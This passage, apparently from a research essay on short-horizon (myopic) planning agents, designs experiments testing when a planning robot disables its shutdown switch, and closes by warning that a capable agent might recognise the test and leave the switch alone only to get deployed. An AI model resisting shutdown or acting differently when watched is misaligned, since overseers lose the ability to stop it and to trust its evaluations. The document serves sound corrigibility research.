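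Myopic agents might even help with long-term goals. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but does not know how. An AI proposes a plan and then the next steps as events unfold. It acts only to get the immediate reward for each proposal. If the person can recognize good steps but can't think of them, the AI's best way to earn reward is to propose steps that lead to the billion dollars.

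This AI has a short-term objective, but it may have to simulate a year to write a good plan. A cap on H could therefore rule it out while allowing a three-step planner that resists shutdown because of its terminal value.

Some people think that safety will require an ambitious project that only a very powerful AI with long-term goals could carry out. Carlsmith gives this less weight than its main proponents do, because checking a plan can be easier than producing it. But Carlsmith considers four other doubts fair:

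- The necessary work may be too hard for people even to check.
- Developers may not have enough control over an AI's goals to make them short-term.
- Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-sighted agent into a dangerous long-term one.
- Training agents directly on long-term goals may work better, so developers may do that instead.

If the person in the example is fooled, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but fail, rather than plans for a takeover. That is less reassuring when a failed plan could do great harm. The third doubt is easy to picture with a truncated planner, because a developer who already has a suitable value function can make the planner far-sighted by adding one term to its score.

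People also want AI systems to avoid harm in the distant future. For example, a developer wants a model to refuse to help build a bomb that will not go off for ten years. Carlsmith suggests that people could sometimes consider such effects themselves instead of giving the AI a long-term goal.

Carlsmith's later essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) adds that a research field can have a long-term aim even if none of the AI systems working in it has one. It also suggests that the first doubt is most serious for conceptual work, such as identifying new ways AI could become dangerous, because people may have little except thought and argument to check it with. A short-sighted system would be easier to supervise in experimental research, which people can check against further results.

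### Testing a planner

The robot with one chance to disable its switch provides a simple test. It can see a countdown to the shutdown, which is ten steps away, and disabling the switch costs two steps of reward. As long as H is below ten, no plan reaches the shutdown. Researchers would train every value function on the same recorded experience, counting shutdown as termination, and then change one part of the agent at a time. If the value, the model and the search are all accurate, the results should be as follows:

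| What changes | What stays fixed | Expected choice |
|---|---|---|
| H, from 1 to 9 | Value trained with gamma at 0.99 | Disables the switch at every H |
| Gamma in the value's training, from 0.5 to 0.99 | H at 5, gamma in the planner's score at 0.99 | Works below about 0.82, disables the switch above it |
| H, from 1 to 15, without a terminal value | Gamma at 0.99 | Works up to H = 12, disables the switch from 13 |
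| The operators cancel the shutdown | H at 5, value trained with gamma at 0.99 | Works |

The threshold of 0.82 comes from comparing what the robot gives up with what the value function adds. Disabling the switch costs it 1.99 in the first two steps. If $\gamma_V$ is the gamma used to train the value, the robot disables the switch when

$$0.99^5 \cdot \frac{\gamma_V^5}{1-\gamma_V} > 1.99$$

The fraction is the difference in value between a robot with a disabled switch and one with five steps left. The threshold was 0.869 when gamma also changed in the planner's score.

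If the robot disables the switch with the terminal value but works without it at the same H, the incentive comes from the value. If lowering only the value's gamma also makes the robot work, the incentive depends on how far into the future the value extends. If the robot starts disabling the switch only when H reaches 13, with or without the value, the value gives it no effective reason to disable the switch. If it disables the switch even when no shutdown is coming, something else is responsible, perhaps a policy network that keeps proposing that action.

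If a robot leaves the switch alone, testing it with a harmless payoff helps to explain why. Suppose it can give up the same two steps of reward for a bonus of 20 that arrives ten steps from now, worth about 18 after discounting. If it takes the bonus but doesn't disable the switch, it can look past its five-step plan. Its learned terminal value may not account for the shutdown, which can happen when training treats interruptions as overrides.

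In both versions, the first steps should earn nothing by themselves, so that the robot has no short-term reason to take them.

### How the test could mislead

The robot might leave the switch alone because its search never finds the way to disable it. Suppose there are ten possible actions at each step. If disabling the switch takes two exact actions, at least one of 512 random sequences will include them about 99% of the time. If it takes four, the chance is about 5%. Researchers can check for this by adding the sequence that disables the switch to the candidates and comparing its score with the score for working.

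Changing H also changes which states the value function must estimate. With H at 1, a plan to disable the switch ends with the switch half disabled. That state's true value is 99, but if training never included it and the network's estimate is below about 9.7, the robot works instead of disabling the switch. With H at 5, the simulation continues past the half-disabled state, so the same robot might disable the switch. The longer plan would only have avoided a bad estimate, but it would look as though it had created the incentive.

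To prevent this, training should include episodes that start with the switch half or fully disabled. Researchers should also run a version without those episodes to test how the learned value generalizes, because a deployed robot may never have practiced disabling its switch.

Even when a search like MuZero's plans past the shutdown, it still relies on the network's value there, which can be wrong. Suppose H is 12 and the network wrongly gives a switched-off robot a value of 100. Working then scores 98.20 and disabling the switch scores 98.01, so the robot works because of the error. Researchers should check that the value of being switched off is close to zero.

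The learned model may also be wrong about unfamiliar behavior, as MuZero's was. Changing H or gamma can change the robot's behavior and so expose such errors. Researchers would do best to begin with the real simulator, exact values and a search of every possible plan. With two actions, there are only 32 five-step plans. They could then replace the exact parts with learned ones, one at a time, and see which replacement changes the choice.

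### Existing experiments

A brief literature search found no published experiment that runs this test on an agent like MuZero or TD-MPC, but it may have missed one. Jordana and colleagues varied H while keeping the learned value fixed in a pendulum experiment, but that experiment did not involve shutdown.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a related experiment with a planner that adds a learned Q-value to its score. In a simulated task called double-gates+, the researchers compared horizons of 1, 5 and 9 steps on reward and on how often a safety shield had to intervene. The 5-step agent did much better than the 1-step agent on both measures, while the 5-step and 9-step agents eventually performed equally well.

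The agent's score at H = 1 still included the Q-value, so the poor result does not show that the agent had a shorter-term objective. Its value estimates may have been too inaccurate to guide it without more simulation. The experiment also compared agents as they learned, so their value estimates could differ along with H.

A small robot would not know that researchers were testing it, but a much more capable agent might, and it could leave the switch alone to get deployed. Cohen warned in the Center for AI Policy interview that a method could work on every current system for years and then fail on the first one that recognizes the test. Researchers could inspect the planner's scores as well as its behavior, but a low score for disabling the switch during a test would not rule out a high score in real use if the value function had learned to distinguish the two.
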